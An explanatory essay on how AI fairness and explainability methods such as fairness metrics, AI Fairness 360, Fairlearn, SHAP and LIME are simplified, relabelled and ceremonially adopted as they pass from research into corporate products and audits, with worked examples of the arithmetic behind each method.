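# How AI Safety Research Methods Change When Companies Adopt Them

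## How a research method reaches a company

Researchers have developed many methods for explaining, testing and correcting AI systems. Most people who use these methods at work did not help invent them. They encounter a method as a software library, a screen in a cloud product, a short course, a line in a checklist or an auditor's form. By then, several groups have usually reworked it to suit their own needs. Companies use AI systems in decisions about loans, jobs and insurance claims, so it matters whether the reworked version still helps anyone find and fix a faulty system.

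### Three research fields and the people who use their methods

*Alignment research* is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and how to find out when they do not. Its methods include red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm, and preference training, which adjusts a system using judgments about which of its answers are better.

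*Explainable AI* is the study of how to explain to people why a model (a program trained on past data to make predictions) produced a particular output. Much of the field works on post-hoc explanations, which software calculates after training without simplifying the model. The two best-known techniques are SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the input features, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case.

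*Algorithmic fairness* is the study of how a model's decisions and errors differ between groups of people, such as women and men, and how to reduce these differences.

A corporate practitioner is anyone who uses one of these methods at work without having developed it. Data scientists are the obvious example, but practitioners' jobs and backgrounds vary widely. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, recruited a data scientist at a financial firm, machine learning engineers in legal technology, a manager at a consultancy and a data science manager in oil and gas. One participant had studied sociology and another human rights. Large companies now also employ specialists in "responsible AI", the industry's usual term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in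 *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and found dedicated engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Risk officers, compliance staff and software buyers are practitioners too, even if they never look at the code.

Explanation and fairness tools are the best cases to start from, because companies have used them longest and researchers have studied them most. Fairness testing, explainability and documentation are the three tasks that researchers explored most often in the 161 studies. Before 2022, many practitioners had never heard of the toolkits. Studies since 2023 describe people using them in daily work, and practitioners say they make the work easier to start. Most of this evidence is practitioners' own account of what they do, since Deng and colleagues counted 106 studies that used interviews and only two that ran controlled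 experiments.

These tools came largely from machine learning, law and human-computer interaction rather than alignment research. A finding about them applies to red teaming or a safety benchmark only where the same mechanism is at work. If people misread a fairness score because a product reduces it to pass or fail, they are likely to misread a safety score in the same format. But a finding about the arithmetic of approval rates doesn't apply to a chatbot that writes free text, because the chatbot has no approval rate.

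### From paper to audit

A research method usually reaches a company in six steps, with different people repackaging it at each step. The needs in the last column are partly inferred from what each group publishes and sells.

| Step | Who does the repackaging | What they need from the method |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Researchers in universities and company laboratories | A precise definition and a result that other researchers will accept |
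| Open-source library | Company laboratories and volunteer maintainers | Code that fits the tools data scientists already use |
| Cloud or vendor product | Product teams at software companies | A feature that non-specialists can operate and that helps to sell the platform |
| Course | Training companies and vendors | An exercise that a learner can finish quickly |
| Standard or checklist | Governments, international bodies, compliance teams | A recognised measure that they can name across many industries |
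| Audit | Internal or outside auditors | A fixed procedure, a pass mark and a record they can defend to a regulator |

Fairness metrics have made it from research papers into companies. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two of the most widely used. "Equal opportunity" requires that, among people who would repay a loan, the same share of each group gets one. "Equalised odds" adds the same requirement for people who would default. Using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, they calculated that a lender would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalised odds. They also proved that two situations most people would judge differently can produce identical statistics, so no test of this type can tell them apart. They concluded that neither passing nor failing such a test proves whether a system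 is fair. The metric is meant to flag concerns, which someone who knows the domain then has to investigate.

Two years later, a team at IBM put that work, with techniques from seven other papers, into a free Python package. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes more than 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias. Data scientists can run them with the same few commands they use in an ordinary machine learning library. The team said it wanted to move fairness algorithms from research into industrial use. It also kept a version of the earlier caution, writing that no single metric suits every context and that users must choose carefully. IBM moved the project to the Linux Foundation's AI branch in July 2020.

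Microsoft's equivalent, Fairlearn, began in May 2018 and moved to independent governance in 2021. Its maintainers were, if anything, more cautious. In *Fairlearn*, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) write that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system, that their documentation avoids legal terms, and that it may sometimes be right to argue against deploying the system at all. On the whole, the caveats in the research papers carried over to the software libraries.

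They did less well in some of the products. IBM (2019) demonstrated how to automate the choice of a model for both accuracy and fairness, using AI Fairness 360 and Lale, another open-source library. Lale wraps the fairness functions of AI Fairness 360, and its combined score for accuracy and fairness is now an option in AutoAI, an IBM product that builds and ranks models automatically. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* presents only one of the 71 or so metrics in AI Fairness 360, the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. In its example, an insurer approves 80% of men's claims and 60% of women's, which gives a ratio of 0.75. Because this is below the usual threshold of 0.8, "the model is considered to be biased". AutoAI can also flag columns that probably hold sensitive attributes, if they are in English. The instructions include no warning like the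 one from Hardt and his co-authors.

Microsoft introduced a Responsible AI dashboard in December 2021, according to *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning* (Minsoo, 2022). Its fairness component comes from Fairlearn, whose community has stopped developing its own dashboard and whose user guide now refers readers to Microsoft's. Microsoft's dashboard measures disparities, but reducing them requires separate tools. It also exports a PDF scorecard, which Microsoft suggests attaching to compliance reports or sharing with colleagues "to build trust and get their approval". A data scientist who uses the results to get approval, rather than to debug a model, has a reason to prefer reassuring charts.

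Companies can keep a research method's warnings when they turn it into a product. Microsoft's *Use Azure Machine Learning with the Fairlearn open-source package* tells users near the top that fairness assessment "is not a purely technical exercise". Other vendors emphasize convenience. DataRobot's *Fairness tab* describes an "at-a-glance" fairness indicator for each model in use. Only customers of one DataRobot product can see the indicator.

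Courses then teach people to use the product. The training company Pluralsight offers a 45-minute lab, *Assess Fairness and Mitigate Bias*, which it updated in April 2026. Learners prepare a credit-risk model, build Microsoft's dashboard and look for disparities between age groups. Such short formats suit practitioners like those whom Deng, Nagireddy and their co-authors observed in 2022, who wanted toolkits they could learn quickly because their employers gave them little time. The researchers blamed the same lack of time for much of the misuse they saw.

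Next, official bodies list or recommend the tools. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined such guidance from governments and intergovernmental bodies in *Risky Analysis*, a study for the World Privacy Forum. According to IAPP's *The well intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, they found 15 catalogue entries that used or mentioned SHAP, LIME or the four-fifths rule, the American rule of thumb behind IBM's 0.8. Scholars have criticised all three. The OECD official in charge agreed with the concerns and said that her organisation could not vet every tool. The steps can also overlap. One catalogue entry, OECD's *Bias mitigation of predictive models using AI Fairness 360 toolkit*, is a tutorial on the free library whose first instruction is to log in to Watson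 Studio, IBM's commercial platform.

Finally, an audit needs a pass/fail threshold. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) examines how seven toolkits and products handle this. Aequitas, an open-source auditing toolkit, passes a model if each group's figure is within 80% to 125% of the reference group's, and it applies that band to both error rates and selection rates. Fairlearn has no suggested threshold. The paper describes a data scientist who looked for one in Fairlearn, found nothing, then turned to AI Fairness 360 and used 80%. Evidently, users as well as vendors push for a simple number.

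### Simplification, relabelling and misrepresentation

A method can change on this route in ways that differ a good deal in seriousness.

*Simplification* leaves out detail without making what remains false, and it is often useful. In early designs for the AI Fairness 360 website, visitors had to pick a dataset, one or two sensitive attributes and a single metric from a list of up to five. Bellamy and colleagues report that this overwhelmed even people who knew AI, because they were not yet equipped to make those choices. In the final design, visitors pick a dataset and see five metrics for each of two attributes, without having to choose the attributes or a metric themselves.

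Simplification can also remove information that readers need. IBM's *Configuring fairness evaluations* says that if a group's rate of favourable outcomes is 70% and the threshold is 80%, the monitor detects bias. But the threshold applies to the ratio between two groups' rates, and the example gives only one of them. If the other group's rate were 85%, the ratio would be about 0.82 and the model would pass.

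*Relabelling* means giving a calculation a name that implies more than the calculation shows. The clearest case is "disparate impact". In the United States this is a body of discrimination law, and a finding under it requires choosing a comparison population, using a suitable statistical test and considering any defence that the practice serves a business need. The four-fifths rule is a small and fairly weak part of that law. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of employment discrimination, but courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

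In 2015 a computer science paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the four-fifths rule into a formula and called the result disparate impact. According to Watkins and colleagues, the method lost first the role of the enforcement agencies and then the restriction to employment. After that, the comparison with the highest-rated group became a comparison with the majority. AI Fairness 360 and Salesforce's Einstein adopted the legal name, while Fairlearn calls the same quantity a selection rate ratio. A bank employee who has computed it under the name "disparate impact" could easily believe that a legal check is complete.

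*Misrepresentation* is a claim about a system that the evidence does not support. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a complaint against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software for home security systems. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had advertised its software as having zero gender or racial bias without evidence. The company settled, and the FTC has since made its order final, but no court ruled on the allegations.

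Real cases do not always fit a single category. AutoAI's ratio is a reasonable simplification, but calling a model biased because its ratio is 0.75 looks more like relabelling, because Hardt and his co-authors firmly refused to draw that conclusion from richer statistics.

### When a packaged method adds oversight

Oversight capacity is the ability to detect and understand a fault in an AI system, and to have the fault corrected or the system stopped. A packaged method adds to that capacity only if it detects the fault, someone understands the result, that person has the authority to act, and the system changes.

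If the insurer in IBM's example runs the test and gets 0.75, the software has detected a disparity. Somebody must then understand that the number only compares approval rates, so the next step is to check whether the rejected claims were valid. That person must be able to delay the model or order a new one, and the insurer must then do it. If an analyst reads the result correctly but a manager launches the model anyway, the company has recorded the problem without exercising oversight.

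The middle two conditions seem the most likely to fail. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the 2026 review found that even practitioners with responsible-AI duties often lack the expertise to carry them out, and more than 120 mentioned that companies give such work lower priority than other AI development. The people with authority may also not be the people who understand the method. Microsoft's dashboard is meant for both the data scientists who debug models and the product managers and risk officers who review them before release, so a good deal depends on what the reviewers can learn from a PDF.

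Some products let a company correct a model's bias without finding out what caused it. When AutoAI reports bias, IBM suggests switching on the combined score and running the experiment again. The software then searches for a model that does well on both accuracy and the ratio, and nobody has to ask why women's claims failed more often. Hardt and colleagues warned in 2016 that a lender can equalise approval rates by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another. The ratio would then be perfect, but the model would still be bad at recognising who in the second group deserves a loan.

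## Why a company may adopt a method without changing its decisions

A company can buy a fairness tool, train its staff to use it and file the results, and still launch every model it would have launched anyway. Sociologists have been explaining similar behaviour since the 1970s, with most of their evidence coming from schools, hospitals and ordinary employers. That evidence applies to AI where the problem is the same, as it often is. A lender can't easily prove that its model is fair, just as a school can't easily prove that its pupils learned anything.

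### Adopting a structure for its legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many of a company's departments, policies and procedures exist because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them, rather than because they coordinate its work, as is usually assumed. Investors, insurers and courts see a company with a safety department as responsible and one without as negligent, even if their safety records are equally good. Meyer and Rowan called these expectations "myths" because people take the value of a practice for granted and don't check whether it works in the particular case.

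In one of their examples, companies commission econometric analyses even though "no one may read, understand, or believe them". The analyses still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can use them to show that they acted prudently. A SHAP explanation chart in a model's approval file could serve both purposes even if no one had looked at it.

An adopted structure can interfere with the work, for instance when a general rule doesn't suit a particular case. A company could drop the rule, but it would lose the approval that came with it. Admitting that the rule doesn't work would be just as damaging. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations mostly choose *decoupling* instead, which means they keep the formal structure but don't make daily work follow it. Managers delegate to professionals and avoid supervising them closely. They measure activity instead of results, as when a hospital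 reports how many patients it treated but not how many it cured. Inspections become ceremonial because real ones would put the failures on record.

Decoupling could happen in a lender's routine work. Its policy might require a fairness test before each launch, which a data scientist runs only after managers have fixed the launch date. The lender would then follow its policy but make the same decision it would have made without the test.

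The theory also predicts that this will be more common where results are hard to inspect. Customers can inspect a car, so a bad car loses its maker sales, but schools rely on credentials and public trust because their graduates can't be inspected in the same way. Some of an AI model's results are easy to inspect and others are not. When a fraud model misses fraud, the company loses money and somebody notices. A lender never sees the repayments it would have received from people its credit model wrongly rejected. One would therefore expect more ceremonial adoption of fairness methods than of accuracy methods.

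Meyer and Rowan illustrated their propositions but left others to test them. They also took no position on whether decoupled organisations perform worse overall.

### How company practice becomes the legal standard

The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that some outside expectations of companies come from the companies themselves. American civil rights law bans discrimination at work, but the statutes don't specify which offices or procedures employers should set up. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) uses the example of internal grievance procedures. Professionals such as personnel managers promoted them, employers adopted them to cut costs and signal compliance, and courts then began to treat them as part of what fairness requires. Edelman calls this process *legal endogeneity*, meaning that organisations help define what the laws they are under demand.

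In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They looked for "judicial deference", in which a judge treats the existence of a policy as evidence against discrimination without asking whether the policy works. Deference became more common over the period, and was most likely when the employee had little clout and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly.

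In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee claimed that her supervisor had harassed her. The employer told staff to report harassment first to their immediate supervisor, who in her case was the man she was accusing, and its policy did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to measure how judges' deference relates to who wins. Its regression controls for the type of court, the kind of claim and the employee's characteristics, among other things. Each policy or procedure that a judge deferred to without examining it is associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. The fall is only slightly larger, about 70%, for each one that a judge examined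 and found adequate. By 1999, more than 35% of district court opinions involved deference, up from 20% to 30% in the 1970s and 1980s.

A judge may reach a verdict first and cite the policy afterwards, so these figures don't prove that deference decided the cases. Krieger and colleagues doubt that judges often did this, because the association was just as strong in cases where the law forbids judges to draw inferences in the employer's favour. It was also strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to side with employees. The researchers' preferred explanation is that judges take a mental shortcut, in which an employer with formal procedures seems rational and a rational employer seems unlikely to discriminate.

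Judges can avoid the shortcut by asking how a company applied its policy. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), the company said it had refused a woman a promotion because of its rule against employing relatives. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and ruled in her favor.

A regulator deciding whether a lender took reasonable care with a model can't observe care directly either. If the regulator accepts a dashboard as proof, lenders have good reason to buy one but little reason to find out whether it works. For AI this is still a prediction, because the court evidence stops in 1999 and covers only American employment law. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools is one place to check it.

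### Audits that check the procedure

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that outside audits often fail to prevent this, although they are meant to check what an organisation does in practice as well as its policy. Auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and government programmes, where success is much harder to define. Auditors can't judge every operation or lecture, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling its own quality.

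His second point is that audits change what they examine. A summary of his research published by REF, the British scheme for assessing university research, describes organisations that made themselves auditable by creating more and more quantitative measures of performance. Its main example is "value for money" audits of public services, which were supposed to find out whether policies were effective but tended to concentrate on measurable outputs and costs.

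An AI auditor can easily confirm that a company ran a fairness test, that the ratio was above 0.8 and that a manager signed the form. Finding out whether the model treats people properly is harder, because the auditor needs to know what happened to them afterwards, and the company may never have collected that information. A company that expects such an audit will sensibly concentrate on the records the auditor can check.

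Auditing can still be useful. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) describes how audit keeps reproducing the conditions for more audit, but concludes that it doesn't inherently destroy value and may add some. For instance, an investigator can at least learn from a signed record who saw a bad result and approved the model anyway.

### Using the tool as intended and still missing the fault

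Even a company that runs every test and acts on the results may be no better at finding bad systems. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish *policy–practice decoupling*, where an organisation doesn't do what its policy says, from *means–ends decoupling*, where it does but the activity has little connection with the goal. They argue that means–ends decoupling is now more common and more consequential, because pressure for transparency makes it harder for organisations to ignore their own policies. Organisations with this gap between means and ends tend to build increasingly complex internal structures, constantly reform themselves and divert resources from their core goals.

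The means–ends gap is also harder to spot. A missing file shows that a lender never ran its fairness test, but the files will all be in order if it faithfully ran a test that measures the wrong thing.

Fairness software can measure the wrong thing because of how programmers work. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five mistakes that follow from treating fairness as a property of a model, when it belongs to the system of people and rules around the model. One of them, the *portability trap*, is assuming that a solution designed for one social setting will work in another. Programmers can fall into it because they learn to value code that runs anywhere. They can use the same machine learning library to predict who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee, since each task sorts cases into two classes,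 so one fairness module seems to suit all three.

The consequences of an error depend on where a model is used. If a résumé screen lets a weak candidate through, the employer wastes an interview, but if it rejects a good one, that person loses a chance at the job. Before a criminal trial, a false alarm about a defendant's risk can keep that person in jail. An employer may therefore care most about equalising wrongful rejections across groups, and a court about equalising false alarms. Even two courts may need different measures. IBM carried a measure from one setting to another when it used 0.8, a threshold from American hiring rules, to judge an insurer's claims model.

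Selbst and colleagues use the term *framing trap* for a related mistake, which is to leave out the people who act on a model's output. Their example is software that estimates the risk that a defendant won't appear in court. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it recommends release for 70% of defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow 90% of those recommendations for the first group and 70% for the second, and release nobody else. The release rates are then 63% and 49%, a ratio of 0.78, so the court's decisions fail a fairness test that the software's recommendations pass perfectly.

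Selbst and colleagues recommend including judges, managers and institutions when designing and assessing such a system. They acknowledge that a tool fitted to one setting is no longer portable. This is a serious drawback for a vendor that hopes to sell the same product to banks, insurers and employers. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how often companies make these mistakes.

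### From greenwashing to safety-washing

People outside sociology use blunter terms for this. The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment, when the hotels mainly benefited by saving on laundry. By the late 2010s, critics of AI companies and of official AI guidelines had adapted the word. In 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the group's own guidelines "ethics washing".

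The term "safety-washing" came into use on online forums for AI safety researchers in 2022. It meant misleading people into thinking that an AI product was safe or that its developer made safety a high priority. Forum writers thought a company might do this by choosing whichever approach to safety cost it least, by using the word "safety" for making a chatbot inoffensive, or by setting up a safety team that it showed off to journalists but gave little power. *Safetywashing*, a later benchmark study, narrowed the term to progress in general ability that developers present as progress in safety.

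The term "safety-washing" met an objection almost immediately. A factory's emissions can be measured, but AI researchers disagree about what makes a system safe. Someone who works on reducing bias in medical software, and who finds the case for fearing human extinction weak, can honestly claim to work on AI safety. If a colleague with other priorities called that safety-washing, the word would mean little more than disagreement. This is a good reason not to judge a company by its choice of topic. The objection has less force when the term is used only for presenting a result as evidence of safety when it gives little or none, because researchers can check whether a test detects the faults it is supposed to detect.

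The narrower definition also leaves out motive. "Washing" suggests that somebody is lying, and some companies do lie, but a result can mislead people without anyone lying. For example, a researcher might publish a metric with warnings, a product team might drop the warnings to save space, an analyst might report a pass, and an executive might tell customers that the model is fair. Each of them may believe what they say. Meyer and Rowan likewise thought that the confidence people show in ceremonial structures is "in no way fraudulent".

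In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinationals through 359 interviews with people inside and outside the companies. They found that companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the company, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes arose unintentionally.

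The right remedy depends on the motive. Penalties may deter a company that knows its claim is false, but they won't help an analyst who has misread a ratio and needs a better tool or training. It's also possible that nobody was deceived. *Do policymakers mean what they say?* challenges the usual assumption that officials who promote a practice expect organisations to take it seriously. If a regulator mainly wanted to be seen to act, a company that supplies the paperwork has done what the regulator wanted.

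### When a gesture becomes binding

Symbolic adoption is sometimes useful. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, writing about corporate social responsibility in 2013, argued that a company's statements about ideals it hasn't yet reached, which they called "aspirational talk", can lead to improvement even when they run well ahead of practice. Once a company has announced a standard, employees and critics can quote it back to the company. Companies would presumably aim lower if they could announce only what they already did.

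In 2010, Tim Hallett reported something like this at an American elementary school. The school had long accepted accountability in principle while leaving teachers alone in their classrooms. Then a new principal began to enforce it, a change Hallett called *recoupling*. This closed the gap between policy and practice, but it threw the school into turmoil because the teachers had organized their work around that gap.

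Pretending to adopt a method can also lead people to adopt it in practice. *Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) describes the arrival of an algorithmic tool in a sales organisation. Employees who disliked the change pretended to go along with it, and their pretence led, against their intentions, to the tool's full adoption. This is the closest case to the use of AI in a company's business, but it supports only half of the optimistic argument, because the tool's full adoption doesn't show that decisions improved.

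Enforcement seems to distinguish the cases in which symbolic adoption became real from the others. Krieger and colleagues cite research on American employers in which hiring and promotion goals increased the number of women and minority managers when the goals had deadlines and the company was accountable for meeting them, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. By analogy, a promise to test models for bias is most likely to bind a company if a customer has written the test into a contract, or if an employee can withhold a signature until someone fixes the fault. Without such enforcement, the promise may just as easily reassure critics and delay stricter rules. The school and the sales organisation show that symbolic adoption can become real, but two cases cannot show how often it does.

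### What each theory predicts

These theories lead to different predictions about a company that has bought an explanation or fairness tool. Most of the predictions below are inferences, because the older theories predate such tools.

| Theory | Who uses the tool | Whether a bad result stops a launch | Whether outcomes improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption for legitimacy (Meyer and Rowan) | Specialists, while the managers who decide rarely look | Rarely, as the test comes after the decision | Little, and the company collects few data on it |
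| Law shaped by company practice (Edelman and colleagues) | Compliance staff and lawyers, especially after a complaint | Rarely, as having a procedure is defence enough | Little for those affected, though the company wins more disputes |
| Audit as ritual (Power) | Staff preparing for the auditor | Only if the result breaks a rule that the auditor checks | The audited figures improve and others may not |
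| Means–ends decoupling (Bromley and Powell) | The intended users, following the policy | Sometimes, but for faults that matter less | Little, despite real effort |
| Symbolic adoption becoming real (Pachidi and colleagues) | Few people at first, then people with authority | More often as time passes | Possibly, if the tool measures the right thing |

The number of launches a company has stopped is hard to interpret by itself. A company that has never stopped one may be ignoring its tests, or its engineers may be fixing models before anyone needs to step in. In the second case, the model changes between the bad test result and the launch, and the people it had been failing should get better decisions.

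## What explanation tools calculate and what their charts leave out

A data scientist who uses LIME or SHAP to explain why a model rejected a loan application gets a list of features with a number beside each. The numbers depend on the method's assumptions as well as on the model, though the list can look like a direct measurement of the model. Different assumptions can give different reasons for the same rejection, so a company that explains every decision may still look for a fault in the wrong place.

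### How LIME explains one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME as a way to explain any model without examining its internal workings. A complex model can behave quite simply on inputs close to a single case, so LIME describes its behaviour only there. It makes many altered copies of the case (for a text, by deleting words at random) and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The user sees a handful of coefficients from that linear model.

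LIME fits the simple model g that minimizes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))². Here f(z) is the complex model's score for an altered copy z, and π(z) is the weight of that copy, which shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. Someone has to decide how quickly the weight shrinks. If it shrinks slowly, LIME describes a wide area in which the complex model may not be simple. If it shrinks quickly, only a few copies count, and the result depends more on which copies LIME happened to draw.

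LIME can find real faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation showed what needed fixing in the data, which the accuracy figure had hidden.

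Ribeiro and colleagues also noted that LIME fails when a model's behaviour is highly irregular even close to the case, because no linear model can describe it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to users, who could then discount a poor explanation.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's features, and the winnings are the difference between one person's score and the average score. As the features become known one at a time, each one raises or lowers the expected score by an amount that can depend on which features came before it. SHAP averages each feature's change to the score over every possible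 order.

The formula for the credit φ that goes to feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every group S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when i joins S, where v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known.

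Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only SHAP has three properties together: the contributions add up exactly to the score, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. Exact addition is attractive to a lender because the numbers in the explanation balance. But it shows only that SHAP has divided up the whole difference between the applicant's score and the score used for comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that exact addition doesn't show that the lender compared the applicant with an appropriate person.

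### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most models can't produce a score with some of their inputs blank. To calculate v(S), SHAP must fill in the absent features with values from other people and average the resulting scores. Lundberg and Lee defined this average conditionally, using values typical of people who share the known features. Because those values are hard to estimate, Lundberg and Lee also offered a shortcut that treats the absent features as independent of the known ones. According to *shapr* (2025), the shortcut is still widely used because it is simpler to compute and the software is easy to use.

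The choice can change the answer completely. Suppose a model's score is 10 times x1, and the model doesn't use a second feature, x2. In the data, x2 always equals x1. Half the people are at (0,0) and score 0, and the other half are at (1,1) and score 10. The average score is 5, so for a person at (1,1), SHAP has the 5 points above average to divide between the two features.

| What SHAP treats as known | Expected score, absent features drawn independently | Expected score, absent features drawn conditionally |
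|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| x1 only | 10 | 10 |
| x2 only | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The methods differ only in the row for x2. With independent draws, knowing x2 doesn't help predict x1, so the expected score stays at 5. With conditional draws, anyone with x2 = 1 must also have x1 = 1, so the expected score rises to 10.

The two features can be added in either order. With independent draws, x1 adds 5 and x2 adds 0 in both orders, so SHAP assigns 5 to x1 and 0 to x2. With conditional draws, whichever feature comes first adds 5 and the other adds 0, so SHAP averages the two orders and assigns 2.5 to each.

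If the score is a risk of default, x1 might be a missed payment and x2 the use of an overdraft. One setting would attribute the score entirely to the missed payment, and the other would attribute it equally to the missed payment and the overdraft, although the model doesn't use the overdraft. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the two versions using the SHAP library's explainer for linear models, which can calculate both. A data scientist can therefore change the stated reason for a decision without changing the model, the applicant's data or the decision itself.

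*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that if a model uses only one of m fully redundant features, the conditional version divides the credit equally among all m. With ten such features, the one the model uses would get a tenth of the credit and could easily drop off a list of top reasons.

Independent draws create a different problem. To find the expected score when only x1 is known, SHAP runs the model on people with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and no such people exist. This is harmless here because the model ignores x2, but a more complex model could give almost any score to a combination that wasn't in its training data. Some researchers still came to prefer independent draws as a definition because a feature that the model doesn't use then always gets zero, as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley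 Values* (2025) describes. Independent draws may also be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a version that treats every absent feature as independent of all the others clearest, even though it produces even more combinations that no real person has.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that neither independent nor conditional draws are right in general. They trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set the top ones to the average. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the ranking from independent draws. This test somewhat favours independent draws, since it changes one feature and leaves related ones alone, which real applicants often can't do. In a second test, they simulated drug responses that depended on 40 of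 1,000 genes. Conditional draws recovered more of the 40, because the model had used only some of the genes in groups that vary together.

The setting should therefore depend on the purpose of the explanation. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to relate only to factors that the system scored. This favors independent draws, since a conditional explanation could name the overdraft. A fairness reviewer might prefer a conditional explanation because it could reveal that a lender's model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that the lender had removed. When Chen and colleagues built a mortality model without body mass index, the conditional explanation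 still gave the index credit because it is related to features that the model did use.

### Reasons for a loan denial

A lender also has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a SHAP procedure that uses an approved reference profile, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Their example used a profile with a favourable level on every feature, but the procedure also allows one close to the pass mark. Shanklin and colleagues argue for that choice because a rejected applicant needs to know how they fell short of approval rather than how they differ from an excellent customer.

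The comparison can still leave out what an applicant most needs to know. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 points on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP divides the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a letter that lists only two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

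Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example but fail in others. Suppose the model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would assign no effect to either factor, even though they caused the penalty.

### What the usual summary chart hides

SHAP explains one prediction at a time, but developers and managers usually want to know what a model does overall. The SHAP library's standard summary is a bar chart of mean absolute values. For each feature, the library takes the contribution to every person's score, drops the plus or minus sign and averages the results. The feature with the longest bar goes at the top.

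Two very different features can have bars of the same length in a chart of mean absolute SHAP values. Suppose one feature adds 1 point to the scores of half the applicants and subtracts 1 from the rest. Its mean absolute value is 1. Another feature is a fraud marker that appears on the files of one applicant in 100 and lowers the score by about 50.5 points. SHAP measures from the average, so the marker contributes about −50 for the applicant who has it and about +0.505 for each of the other 99. Its mean absolute value is (50 + 99 × 0.505) / 100, which is also about 1. If the marker is a data error, one applicant in 100 wrongly loses about 50.5 points, and a reviewer can't see this from the chart.

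The alternatives that Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, in *Summarize with Caution*, examined include the range between the largest and smallest contributions, and a "typical range" that leaves out the top and bottom 5% of people. Applied to the two features above, they give these results:

| Summary | Plus or minus 1 for everyone | Rare marker |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 1 | 1 |
| Range | 2 | 50.5 |
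| Typical range | 2 | 0 |

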